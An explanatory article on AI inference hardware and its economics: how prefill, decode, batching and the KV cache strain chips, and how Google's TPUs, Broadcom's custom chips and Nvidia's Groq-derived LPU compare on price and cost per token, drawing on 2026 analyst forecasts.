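# Google TPUs, Broadcom custom chips and Nvidia's move into dedicated inference hardware

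## What is inference, and who makes the chips it runs on?

Inference is running a trained artificial-intelligence model to produce answers. Every chatbot reply requires inference, which takes time on a specialised chip in a data centre. Most of companies' spending on these chips goes to Nvidia, the American maker of graphics processing units (GPUs). Google has used its own alternative, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), for more than a decade, and develops most generations of it with the chip company Broadcom. Since 2026 Nvidia has also offered a chip only for inference. Its design came from Groq, a startup whose founder had earlier worked on Google's TPU.

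### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training computes from data before anyone uses the model. Training takes weeks on a great many chips, and its cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. The cost of inference rises with the number of requests and their length. Engineers measure length in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, each roughly a short word or part of one.

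In practice, developers train models almost continuously. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that final training runs took only 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent on research computing in 2024. A lab therefore pays for much more than one run per model, but that spending depends on its research plans rather than its number of users.

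Whether training or inference costs more depends on whose spending is counted. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on training and research in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. For the wider market, the analyst firm Futurum (2026) estimates that inference made up 26.1% of spending on AI platform infrastructure in 2022 and had overtaken training by 2025. Both estimates can be true because a leading lab does far more research than the typical company that rents AI computing.

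In October 2025, Google's *Q3 earnings call* remarks put its token volume at more than 1.3 quadrillion a month, over twenty times that of a year earlier. By May 2026 it had passed 3.2 quadrillion, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. These totals are useful for judging spending on chips, which depends on computing effort, but they are a weaker guide to popularity. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* fairly objects that they reflect computing effort more than real usage. Part of the growth comes from models that write out long chains of intermediate "thoughts" before they answer. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, by the Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026), identifies this as one of several trends that make inference more demanding.

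### One request, step by step

Suppose a user pastes a 3,000-word document into a chatbot and asks for a summary. Software splits the text into about 4,000 tokens, and the chip then works in two phases that strain it in opposite ways.

The first phase is prefill, in which the chip processes the whole input at once. It fetches a block of weights from memory and applies it to all 4,000 tokens before fetching the next, so each weight is used thousands of times per read. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 140 gigabytes (GB). Each token needs about two arithmetic operations per weight, or 560 trillion operations for the whole document. Nvidia lists its 2026 GPU, Rubin, at 4,000 trillion operations a second for two-byte numbers and 19.2 terabytes (TB) a second for reading memory. At those peak rates, the chip needs about 7 milliseconds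 to read the weights and 140 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill.

During decode, the next stage, the model generates its summary one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip cannot compute them in parallel. For every new token it reads all 140 GB of weights again and uses each weight once. The reading still takes 7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.035 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Faster arithmetic units would therefore hardly help. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, supports this with a simulation in which removing half the cores of an H100, Nvidia's 2022 GPU, slowed decode by only 22%.

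Ma and Patterson observe that prefill, the first phase of inference, is much like training, because in both the chip works on many tokens in parallel. Decode, the second phase, is not like training, so a chip that suits training will do well at prefill but waste most of its capacity during decode.

The weights are not all that the chip has to read. A language model works in layers, and in each layer a step called attention relates the current token to every earlier one. To do so it needs two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. Recomputing them every time would be wasteful, so the system stores them in what engineers call the KV cache and rereads the cache for each new token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size in bytes for one request:

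2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

The first 2 stands for key and value, and the last for two bytes per number. A "head" is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, so each token adds about a third of a megabyte to the cache. A conversation of 4,000 tokens therefore needs 1.3 GB, and one of 128,000 needs 43 GB. Older designs need much more. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, would need 618 GB of cache at the longer length, well above the 350 GB of its weights, though it could not take inputs that long.

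### Why providers serve many users together

The remedy for idle arithmetic units is batching. If 50 users are waiting for their next token, the chip can read the weights once and apply them to all 50 requests. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, sets out the simplest version of the economics. Leaving the KV cache aside, the time for one decode step is the larger of two quantities:

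time to read the weights = p × N / B

time to do the arithmetic = 2 × N × b / C

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory speed, C the arithmetic speed and b the number of requests in the batch. Only the second quantity contains b. As long as it is the smaller one, adding a request doesn't raise the cost or slow the other requests. The two quantities are equal at b = p × C / 2B, which is about 208 requests for the Rubin figures above. Beyond that point, each added request lengthens the wait without making tokens cheaper. *Minions* (2025), a paper on sharing work between personal devices and the cloud, also puts the crossover above 100 requests for most models and hardware.

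This result does not hold once the KV cache is included, because each user needs a separate one. CLOVA (2025), the AI arm of the Korean internet company Naver, explains that the weights take up the same space however many people share them, while the caches grow with each request until memory runs out. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory. Loading Llama 3 70B leaves 148 GB, enough for 110 requests of 4,000 tokens or three of 128,000. The chip must also read all those caches at every step. The table covers the 4,000-token requests on one GPU and counts only the time spent reading memory, so real systems will be slower.

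| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | GPU time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 136 | 7.4 ms |
| 10 | 125 | 1,250 | 0.80 ms |
| 50 | 93 | 4,640 | 0.22 ms |
| 110 | 67 | 7,340 | 0.14 ms |

Going from one user to 110 cuts the chip time per token by a factor of about 54 and halves the speed each user sees. Engineers call the speed each user sees interactivity and the chip's total output throughput. The provider pays the same hourly price for the GPU however many tokens it produces, so higher throughput means a lower cost per token. A provider can choose how to balance the two, but it cannot get the highest interactivity and the highest throughput from the same chip at the same time.

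Large services spread a model over many chips, so that each one reads only its share of the weights. This raises speed only up to a point, because the chips have to exchange partial results several times in every layer, and those exchanges take longer as the group grows. In Erdil's simplified model, Llama 3 70B reaches its maximum of 234 tokens a second on 26 H100s, and more chips would slow it down. He concludes that for inference at scale the delay between chips matters more than memory speed, while Patel and Singh treat memory as the decisive constraint. Ma and Patterson list both, and on either account more arithmetic capacity would do little to speed up decode.

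### Two kinds of memory

The memory in these calculations is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. A Rubin GPU has eight stacks. HBM has a large capacity and is fast by ordinary standards, but it is expensive. Ma and Patterson calculate that its price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, and Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage that began in 2025 will last until at least the end of 2027.

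The alternative is SRAM, memory on the processor die. Data has almost no distance to travel, but each bit takes up far more silicon. The Groq 3 LPU, the inference chip Nvidia now sells, has 500 megabytes of SRAM that can transfer 150 TB a second. That is nearly eight times as fast as the HBM on a Rubin GPU, but with less than a five-hundredth of the capacity. Llama 3 70B at two bytes per weight would fill half the memory of one Rubin GPU, or the entire SRAM of 280 LPUs.

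This is why SRAM has not replaced HBM. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) explain in *Nvidia*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that weights quickly fill the SRAM of an LPU system and leave little room for the KV caches of a large batch. Such a system answers each user very fast but serves few users at a time, and GPUs offer higher throughput at lower cost. Ma and Patterson write that Groq and Cerebras, another startup that relied on SRAM, later had to add external memory because language models became too large for their chips to hold.

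### The chips and the companies

A GPU is a general-purpose parallel processor. Engineers first developed it to draw computer graphics, but it also suits AI because both jobs require doing many simple calculations at once. It handles training, prefill and decode, and can run nearly any new kind of model.

A custom accelerator is an AI chip that one company designs for its own workloads. The industry also calls it an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), and Broadcom calls it an XPU. Google's TPU is one example. It has a grid of multipliers that pass data directly from one to the next, which saves trips to memory, according to UncoverAlpha's *The $20 Billion Admission*. Like GPUs, TPUs use HBM and do both training and inference, so the memory problem in decode applies to them as much as to GPUs.

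An LPU, or language processing unit, is Groq's inference processor. It differs from a GPU in its reliance on SRAM and in its scheduling. A GPU schedules tasks as it runs, whereas the LPU's compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, fixes the whole schedule beforehand, down to the clock cycle, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*.

Nvidia sells its systems on the open market to AI labs, cloud providers and hyperscalers (the few technology companies with the largest data centres). Patel and Singh cite estimates that GPUs account for roughly 80% of AI accelerator revenue and that Nvidia alone will keep 70–75% of the market through the decade.

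Google designs TPUs and runs its own products on them, including Search and its Gemini models. For years outsiders could only rent them through Google's cloud service. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) write in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, also for SemiAnalysis, that Google began to compete for other companies' inference work with Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, which customers can rent or buy outright.

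Broadcom turns its customers' designs into chips ready for manufacture and supplies networking equipment to connect them. Unlike Nvidia, it does not offer an AI processor of its own to any buyer. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at the computing power of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's total.

None of these companies owns the factories that make its chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and the capacity of its most advanced production lines limits the whole industry's output. Samsung of South Korea makes the Groq 3 LPU, though Patel and colleagues expect TSMC to make a later generation.

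Jonathan Ross, one of the engineers behind the original TPU, founded Groq in 2016, and the company built its chip for inference from the start. As late as January 2026, Ma and Patterson wrote that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference.

In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion for a licence to Groq's technology and much of its staff. In February 2026, analysts, including some at UBS, described TPUs as a cheaper way to run AI models than Nvidia's GPUs. In March, Nvidia announced LPX, a rack of Groq-designed chips that works alongside its GPUs. LPX could be read as a response to the TPU, which raises the question of whether the TPU's cost advantage pushed Nvidia into building hardware for inference alone.

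## What did analysts say in February 2026?

On 10 February 2026, UBS sent clients a note advising investors in Broadcom. Its author, Timothy Arcuri, forecast that Broadcom would ship 3.7 million TPUs in 2026 and more than 5 million in 2027. *Broadcom's (AVGO) AI Momentum Extends Through 2028, UBS Says* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that he expected Broadcom's AI revenue to triple to about $60 billion in its 2026 financial year, then reach $106 billion in 2027 and $150 billion in 2028.

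Dow Jones, the publisher of Barron's and The Wall Street Journal, reported the forecast the next day. It put the price of a TPU at $10,500 to $15,000, rising toward about $20,000. It gave a general analyst estimate of $40,000 to $50,000 for Blackwell, the generation of GPUs Nvidia was then selling. It also reported that Ironwood matched Nvidia's GB300, a late Blackwell product, in inference but was half as fast in training, and it presented Nvidia's licence from Groq as a possible counter to the TPU.

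Other accounts soon confused who had made which forecast. MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026), published on the cryptocurrency exchange's news page, cites the UBS forecast as evidence that TPUs "are gaining market share" and attributes the $60 billion forecast to Broadcom. Arcuri had forecast shipments without measuring anyone's share of the inference market. That share can't be calculated from the number of TPUs alone, because Google and Anthropic use them for training as well as inference.

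### Checking the revenue forecast

Multiplying chips by price gives a rough check on UBS's $60 billion forecast. At $10,500 each, 3.7 million TPUs would bring in $39 billion, and at $15,000 they would bring in $56 billion. *AI 2030*, a 13 February report from Bank of America's research arm, BofA Securities, puts Broadcom's sales of AI networking equipment at about $10 billion in 2026. Adding that gives a total of $49–66 billion, a range that includes UBS's figure.

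Arcuri counts chips by calendar year and revenue by Broadcom's financial year, which ends around the start of November, so the periods differ slightly. BofA Securities expects Broadcom's total sales to be 12% higher in calendar 2026 than in financial 2026. Raising UBS's figure by 12% gives $67 billion, just above the range. Other products can account for the difference, since Broadcom also makes custom chips for companies besides Google and sells Anthropic complete racks, which contain more than TPUs.

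Arcuri's split by customer also implies a chip price within the reported range. He expected about $30 billion of 2026 revenue to come from Google and most of the remaining TPU revenue from Anthropic's racks. BofA Securities assigns about 1.1 million of the year's TPUs to Anthropic. Subtracting those from UBS's total leaves 2.6 million. If nearly all of them go to Google, the $30 billion works out to roughly $11,500 per chip. This estimate is crude because it mixes two banks' models. The figures are consistent with one another, but they could share the same errors because banks draw on similar information from suppliers.

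In the forecast for 2027, TPU shipments would rise by about 35% and Broadcom's AI revenue by 77%, so its AI revenue per TPU shipped would rise from about $16,000 to $21,000. Part of that increase would come from chips for other customers. Arcuri expected Broadcom to start shipping OpenAI's own design late in 2026 and Anthropic's in the second half of 2027. The rest would have to come from racks and from higher TPU prices, which would narrow the price gap with Nvidia.

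### Other forecasts and the case for Nvidia

Several other firms published forecasts around this time. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports Wells Fargo's, and I/O Fund, an investment research site, reports Morgan Stanley's. Third Bridge, which connects investors with industry specialists, gives the lowest count of TPUs in *Google*, an interview summary.

| Forecaster | TPUs, 2026 | TPUs, 2027 | Broadcom AI revenue, 2026 | Broadcom AI revenue, 2027 |
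|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 3.7 million | over 5 million | $60 billion | $106 billion |
| BofA Securities | 3.5 million | – | $69 billion | $98 billion |
| Wells Fargo | – | – | $53 billion | $93 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | – | 5 million | – | – |
| Third Bridge's expert | 2–3 million | 3–4 million | – | – |

The rows measure slightly different things. UBS's revenue figures are for financial years and BofA Securities' are for calendar years. UBS counts chips that leave Broadcom, while Third Bridge's expert counts chips that Google deploys, and a chip may wait months for a data centre. The expert was also concerned that most AI developers write for PyTorch and CUDA, the software that goes with Nvidia's GPUs, and that Google has kept much of its expertise in TPU software to itself. Events have so far favoured the higher forecasts. UBS later raised its 2027 figure to about 7.3 million TPUs,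 according to LongPort's *Sixth in US Stock History*.

Nvidia's sales can grow even as TPU shipments rise. BofA Securities expected Broadcom's share of AI accelerator sales to grow from 9% in 2025 to 16% in 2026, then stay at about 15% until 2030. It expected Nvidia's share to fall from 85% to 79% in 2026 and to 77% by 2030. Because the market would nearly double in 2026, Nvidia's accelerator sales would still rise from $160 billion to $295 billion. BofA also noted that spending by the large cloud companies other than Google would grow by about $180 billion that year, so Nvidia had room to grow even if Google bought nothing more from it.

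Shares of sales understate the importance of cheap chips. BofA Securities also forecasts capacity by electrical power. On that measure, it expects Broadcom's chips to make up about a fifth of what the industry installs in 2030, compared with 15% by sales, and Nvidia's to make up about two-thirds.

The same report objects to a popular argument for TPUs, that Gemini 3 Pro did so well on reasoning tests because Google trained it on Ironwood. Most rival models were trained on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, from 2022 and 2023, so the comparison was between a new TPU and old GPUs. BofA Securities expected models trained mainly on Blackwell to change the rankings. The objection to using test scores as evidence about hardware is fair, but it doesn't settle how Ironwood and Blackwell compare on cost.

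In February, UBS advised investors to buy both Broadcom and Nvidia. On the day of the Broadcom note, Arcuri (2026) raised his target price for Nvidia's shares from $235 to $245 and repeated his advice to buy them. He also raised his forecast of Nvidia's earnings per share for the year to January 2028 by 10%, to $12.08, when the average forecast among analysts was $9.94. According to Invezz (2026), he told clients that signals from Nvidia's suppliers were still strong and that its managers seemed frustrated by doubts about growth and profit margins.

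### What the chips cost

Price estimates vary because analysts count different things. BofA Securities puts Ironwood at $12,000–15,000 and the GB300 at $35,000–40,000. Its GB300 estimate is slightly below the Blackwell range in the Dow Jones article. I/O Fund gives $30,000–40,000 for a single B200 GPU and $60,000–70,000 for a GB200, a module that joins two B200s to a central processor. A TPU costs less than half as much as a comparable GPU on any of these figures, and about a third as much on most of them.

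Much of the price gap between Google's Ironwood TPU and Nvidia's GB300 is profit. BofA Securities estimates that, after production costs, Broadcom keeps at least 60% of the price of a TPU and Nvidia at least 75% of the price of a GB300. At those margins, Ironwood costs about $5,000–6,000 to produce and a GB300 about $9,000–10,000. If Nvidia accepted Broadcom's margin, it could sell the GB300 for $22,000–25,000, closing more than half of the price gap. Nvidia could therefore compete with cheaper TPUs by cutting its prices, without designing a new kind of chip, but the lower profits would hurt its shareholders.

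The TPU price is also the price Broadcom charges, mostly to Google. A company that rents TPUs through Google's cloud pays Google's margin on top. Anthropic avoids some of that margin by buying racks directly from Broadcom, in two orders worth $21 billion.

### Why a cheap chip does not settle the cost of a token

BofA Securities estimated that the price of a TPU rose from about $5,000 in the sixth generation to $12,000–15,000 in the seventh. The cost per token fell by about 70% between those generations, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis described in Wallstreetcn's *Costs plummeted by 70%! Google TPU is aggressively catching up*. The newer chip produces enough additional tokens to more than offset its higher price.

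Goldman Sachs found that Ironwood's cost per token was roughly equal to that of the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, and slightly lower under some assumptions. An Ironwood chip is about a third of the price of Nvidia's, so chip price alone does not determine cost per token. Goldman Sachs also noted that Nvidia had already moved on to the GB300 by the time Ironwood caught up with the GB200.

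The cost of a token is the full cost of owning and running a system, divided by the number of tokens it produces. The full cost includes chips, networking, central processors, buildings, cooling and electricity, with the purchase price of equipment spread over the years it lasts. BofA Securities estimates that in 2026 the accelerators for one gigawatt of data-centre capacity cost $25 billion from Nvidia and $15 billion from Broadcom. The saving is 40% per gigawatt, compared with about 64% per chip, because a gigawatt can power more TPUs than GPUs. The buyer also has to house and connect the extra chips.

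The number of tokens a GPU produces depends heavily on software. SemiAnalysis ran the language model DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's B300, with requests of about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Without three software improvements, each GPU produced about 1,000 tokens a second. Spreading the model's specialised sub-networks, called experts, over many GPUs and running prefill and decode on separate GPUs raised this to about 8,000. Also letting the model predict several tokens at once raised it to about 14,000.

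If a GPU of this generation costs $37,500 and runs continuously for five years, its purchase price comes to 24 cents per million tokens when it is badly tuned and produces 1,000 tokens a second. When it is well tuned and produces 14,000, the figure is 1.7 cents. A TPU bought for $13,500 would have to produce 360 tokens a second to match the badly tuned GPU and about 5,000 to match the well-tuned one. Whether the TPU is the better buy therefore depends on how well engineers have tuned both chips.

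TPUs would also be cheaper for training if Ironwood trains at half the speed of a GB300, because two TPUs for at most $30,000 would replace a GPU that costs $40,000 or more. But many labs still train on Nvidia's chips, which suggests that other factors, such as software, the difficulty of connecting more chips and the supply of TPUs, also matter a good deal.

The companies also made cost claims in February. In Nvidia's quarterly results, chief executive Jensen Huang called Grace Blackwell, which combines Blackwell GPUs with CPUs, the "king of inference" and said its cost per token was an order of magnitude lower. Nvidia did not name the chip it was comparing against. The size of the claim fits BofA Securities' estimate that Blackwell runs some models 10 to 15 times as fast as Hopper, so the comparison may well be with Nvidia's own older GPUs. OpenAI said Nvidia gave it the best performance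 per dollar for inference, but OpenAI was negotiating a large investment from Nvidia at the time. SemiAnalysis later found in a test that Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Blackwell when both used 8-bit numbers, while Nvidia led with 4-bit ones.

### How much of AI work is inference?

Analysts at the Japanese bank Mizuho estimated that inference makes up 20–40% of AI workloads and will reach 60–80% within five years. Such growth would favor chips that are better at inference than at training. If Ironwood takes the same time as a GB300 on inference but twice as long on training, it would take 1.7 times as long as the GB300 on a workload that is 30% inference, and 1.3 times as long on one that is 70% inference.

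Mizuho's estimate for the present looks low beside Futurum's, in which inference had overtaken training by 2025, but Futurum measured infrastructure spending and Mizuho described workloads. The line between training and inference has also become less clear. The consultancy Deloitte explains that developers now also improve models after the initial training, through extra training, including reinforcement learning, and through longer reasoning when a user asks a question. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many trial answers and learns from their scores. Writing those answers is computationally the same as inference, but a developer would normally count it as training. Mizuho's wide range is therefore reasonable, and it is a more reliable guide to the direction of change than to the present share.

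### How the press read the Groq deal

The first reports on the Groq deal came out before the UBS note. At the end of December, the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia’s Groq bet*, took the deal as a sign that Nvidia doubted GPUs alone would dominate inference, where she described the contest as one over economics. Arcuri, whose TPU forecast later appeared alongside the Groq deal, gave a narrower explanation in a note summarised in dpa-AFX's *UBS belässt Nvidia auf 'Buy'* (2025). He wrote that Groq would prepare Nvidia for high-speed services, for which GPUs are not ideal.

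Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives* (2026), published on 2 February, also focused on speed. Seven sources told the agency that OpenAI was unhappy with how quickly Nvidia's hardware produced answers for certain tasks, such as writing software. OpenAI had looked at chips with large amounts of SRAM, including Groq's, to handle a share of its inference computing that one source said would eventually be about 10%. Another source said that Nvidia's deal ended OpenAI's talks with Groq. The sources are anonymous, but they describe a specific customer's specific complaint, which was not about price. The report also describes TPUs as an advantage for OpenAI's competitors Google and Anthropic.

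The Dow Jones article of 11 February suggested a link between Groq and the TPU, which MEXC's retelling turned into a heading, "Nvidia Responds with Groq Technology". Nvidia's description remained close to Arcuri's. MarketBeat reported that on a call with investors on 25 February, Huang spoke of a licence for low-latency inference technology, which shortens the wait for an answer, and promised more details at Nvidia's GTC conference in March.

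Two days later The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia would present a new inference system at GTC, with a Groq-designed chip and OpenAI among the first customers. Sharma (2026), covering the story in *Nvidia plans new chip to speed AI processing, WSJ reports*, again pointed to OpenAI's wish for faster answers. Holger Mueller of the technology research firm Constellation Research said in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is working on a top-secret AI inference chip* (2026) that such a chip would be a reversal for Nvidia, because a year earlier Huang had presented the existing GPUs as the answer to growing demand for inference. Mueller had no inside account of the decision, but he thought a likely motive was pressure from reports that Google wanted to win business equal to 10% of Nvidia's.

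Nvidia signed the Groq deal in December, so it cannot have been reacting to the forecast that UBS published in February. It could have been reacting to TPUs, which Google had begun selling to outside customers by November 2025, according to *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026). Nvidia launched the Groq 3 LPU in March, only three months after the deal. Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) reasonably infers that most of the development took place before Nvidia was involved.

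## Why can a TPU be cheaper to run than an Nvidia GPU?

TPUs put pressure on Nvidia only if they lower the cost of a token, and a low chip price doesn't guarantee that. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) write in *TPUv7* that Google realised in 2013 it would have to double its data centres to use AI at any scale. It had the first TPU in production by 2016. The design trades some of a GPU's flexibility for faster matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model.

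### How a TPU computes

The core of a TPU is a systolic array, a square grid of simple cells that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Ironwood's grids have 256 rows and 256 columns. Ibarra and colleagues describe how such a grid multiplies a list of inputs by a block of weights:

1. The chip loads one weight into each cell, where it stays.
2. Inputs enter at one edge, one per row, and move along the row from cell to cell.
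3. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to the total from the cell above and passes the new total down.
4. Each column's total leaves the far side of the grid as a finished result.

Column j therefore produces x₁w₁ⱼ + x₂w₂ⱼ + … + x₂₅₆w₂₅₆ⱼ, where x is an input and w is a weight. The chip reads each input once, uses it in 256 multiplications and never writes the intermediate totals to memory. A 256-by-256 grid does 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle, four times as many as the 128-by-128 grids in TPUs up to the fifth generation.

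A large grid is efficient only when the model fills it. If a block of weights is too narrow, the compiler pads it with zeros, and the cells that hold zeros do useless work. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has attention heads 128 numbers wide, so its attention calculations can use at most half of a 256-wide grid. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has heads 64 numbers wide and can use at most a quarter. GPUs work on smaller blocks and lose almost nothing in either case.

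Decode with a single user also wastes the grid, because the chip would load 65,536 weights to process one list of inputs.

TPUs also leave more of the memory management to software. A GPU has hardware caches that automatically keep recently used data near the arithmetic units. On a TPU, the compiler and hand-written routines plan when each block of data moves from HBM into the chip's SRAM. With a good plan, the next block loads while the grid works on the current one, so the grid is never idle, but both blocks have to fit in the SRAM at once. Ibarra and colleagues describe a routine whose blocks were so large that they left almost no room to load the next one early. Computing on smaller blocks raised decode throughput by 49% on a very small model.

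### The network between chips

Each Ironwood chip has direct links to six neighbours, two along each of three axes. Sixty-four chips form a 4 × 4 × 4 cube that fills one rack. The links at the edges of the cube wrap around to the opposite side, which turns each line of four chips into a ring and cuts the longest path along it from three links to two. Engineers call this arrangement a 3D torus.

Copper connects the chips inside a cube. Optical fibre connects each cube to switches that steer light with mirrors and can join any cube to any other. Google can connect 144 cubes, or 9,216 chips, this way. If a chip or link fails, the switches route around it in seconds without a technician. In Nvidia's NVL72 racks, electronic switches connect 72 GPUs, and larger groups need a separate network.

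The maximum TPU group size is less useful than it sounds because a larger group is more likely to contain a failed part, as Patel and colleagues explain. In late 2025 Google offered groups of up to 2,048 chips, still far more than Nvidia's 72. A larger group helps when a model's experts are spread over many chips.

### Ironwood, Blackwell and the eighth generation

Earlier TPUs had much weaker specifications than Nvidia's best GPUs. Ironwood has five times the arithmetic speed of the TPU v5p, the older chip Google used to train Gemini models, and Patel and colleagues put it only about 10% behind the GB200 in both arithmetic and memory speed. Ironwood reached general availability a year after Blackwell. The table combines the comparison by Patel and colleagues with specifications from Patel and Singh and from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026).

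| Chip | Peak arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | HBM | HBM speed | Largest direct network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | 4,614 (8-bit) | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 9,216 chips |
| GB200, per GPU | about 5,000 (8-bit) | 192 GB | about 8 TB/s | 72 GPUs |
| TPU 8t | 12,600 (4-bit) | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 9,600 chips |
| TPU 8i | 10,100 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 1,152 chips |

The GB300 has 288 GB of memory, as much as Rubin, so it can also hold Llama 3 70B and the KV caches of 110 requests of 4,000 tokens each. Ironwood can hold the model and the caches of only 39 such requests.

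Google now designs separate chips for training and inference. It announced its eighth generation of TPUs in April 2026, with TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference and for the later stages of training in which a model writes trial answers. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google split the designs because it had foreseen rising demand for inference several years earlier, and that either chip can run either kind of work. The split isn't entirely new, since the first TPU did only inference.

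Two changes in the 8i target decode. It has 384 MB of SRAM, three times as much as Ironwood, and Vahdat writes that this keeps a model's active working set on the chip. A large model's working set would have to be spread across many chips, because 384 MB holds the KV cache for only about 1,200 tokens of Llama 3 70B. The 8i also replaces the torus network with a layout called Boardfly, in which groups of boards have direct links to one another. This shortens the longest path between chips from 16 hops (4 + 4 + 8, in a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips) to seven. Gupta and Mugazambi write that the change reduces communication delay by up to 50%.

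Google expects the 8t to deliver up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar as Ironwood, and the 8i up to 80% more inference per dollar. An 80% gain would lower the cost per token by 44%. Gupta and Mugazambi claim this gain mainly for large models that have to answer quickly, so the typical gain is probably smaller. The 8i's memory is only 17% faster than Ironwood's, so most of the improvement would have to come from 4-bit numbers, the larger SRAM and the new network.

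In November, Google added two more systems, the 8tx and the 8i Max (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). The 8tx is for confidential work, and the 8i Max has twice the arithmetic, SRAM and memory speed of the 8i. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed all four as "coming soon", so Ironwood was the newest generally available TPU.

### Where the saving comes from

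The largest part of the cost difference is the suppliers' profit. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so its customers paid about four times what its products cost to make. BofA Securities estimates that Broadcom's margin on a TPU is lower. Broadcom's margin also applies to less equipment. Patel and colleagues point out that Nvidia also earns its margin on the processors, switches, memory and cables around the GPU, while Google pays Broadcom's margin mainly on the chip.

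SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* estimates that the full hourly cost of an Ironwood chip is about 44% below that of a GB200 for Google, and up to 30% below for a customer who rents it. If a GB200 costs $100 to run, an Ironwood costs Google about $56 and the customer at least $70, so Google's margin takes up at least about a third of the saving. SemiAnalysis concludes that Google has room to cut its prices.

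Electricity is a small part of the cost of running a TPU. An Ironwood chip draws roughly 600 watts, which costs about 5 cents an hour if electricity is 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google pays $1.03 an hour for the chip in total. Efficiency matters more because a site's power supply limits how many chips it can hold. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), a paper by Google engineers, states that performance per watt has become more important than performance per dollar because electricity for new data centres is scarce. It reports six times as much peak performance per watt for Ironwood as for the TPU v5p, but this comparison with an older Google chip doesn't show that Ironwood uses less energy per token than Blackwell.

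The torus saves money on networking because chips connect directly to their neighbours, so Google buys fewer switches and ports. Each chip needs only 1.5 optical transceivers on average, since most links are short copper cables. The optical parts are more expensive than usual, but Patel and colleagues still judge the whole network cheaper than most switch-based networks. They give no separate figure for this saving.

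The last part is how much of its peak speed a chip reaches in practice. Nvidia advertises the highest clock speed a GPU can reach, even if the GPU can't sustain it under load. In tests designed to push the chips as hard as possible, Hopper reached about 80% of its advertised peak and Blackwell between 70% and 80%. In real training a GPU typically reaches about 30%, because it also waits for data and for other chips.

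Patel and colleagues believe that Anthropic, which employs former Google compiler engineers, can reach 40% utilization on TPUs. They estimate that it pays Google $1.60 an hour. At that price and utilization, useful arithmetic would cost 52% less than on a GB300 at 30%. If the TPU also reached only 30%, the saving would be 37%, and at 19% there would be no saving. Most of the saving comes from the price difference, and the rest depends on a judgement about what Anthropic's engineers can achieve. These figures are all for training, so inference would have to be measured separately.

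### The cost of a million tokens

The standard measure for inference is:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the system / millions of tokens it produces per hour

The number of tokens per hour is the number per second multiplied by 3,600. Nvidia uses the same formula.

Ibarra and colleagues published the first independent inference test of Ironwood in September 2026. They ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open model from Alibaba, using 8-bit numbers. Each request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. When each user received 20 tokens a second, an Ironwood chip processed 9,364 tokens a second, or 33.7 million an hour. At Google's cost of $1.03 an hour for each chip, a million tokens cost 3.1 cents.

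A customer pays more for a TPU than Google does. The study gives Ironwood's lead over Nvidia's GPUs at Google's cost and at a customer's cost, and the difference between the two implies a cost of about $1.21 an hour for a customer that buys its TPUs. The same calculation gives $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300.

| Chip | Cost per hour | Tokens per second at 20 per user | Cost per million | Tokens per second at 100 per user | Cost per million |
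|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood (Google's cost) | $1.03 | 9,364 | 3.1 cents | about 1,860 | 15.4 cents |
| Ironwood (customer's cost) | $1.21 | 9,364 | 3.6 cents | about 1,860 | 18.1 cents |
| B200 | $1.73 | 8,903 | 5.4 cents | about 2,160 | 22.2 cents |
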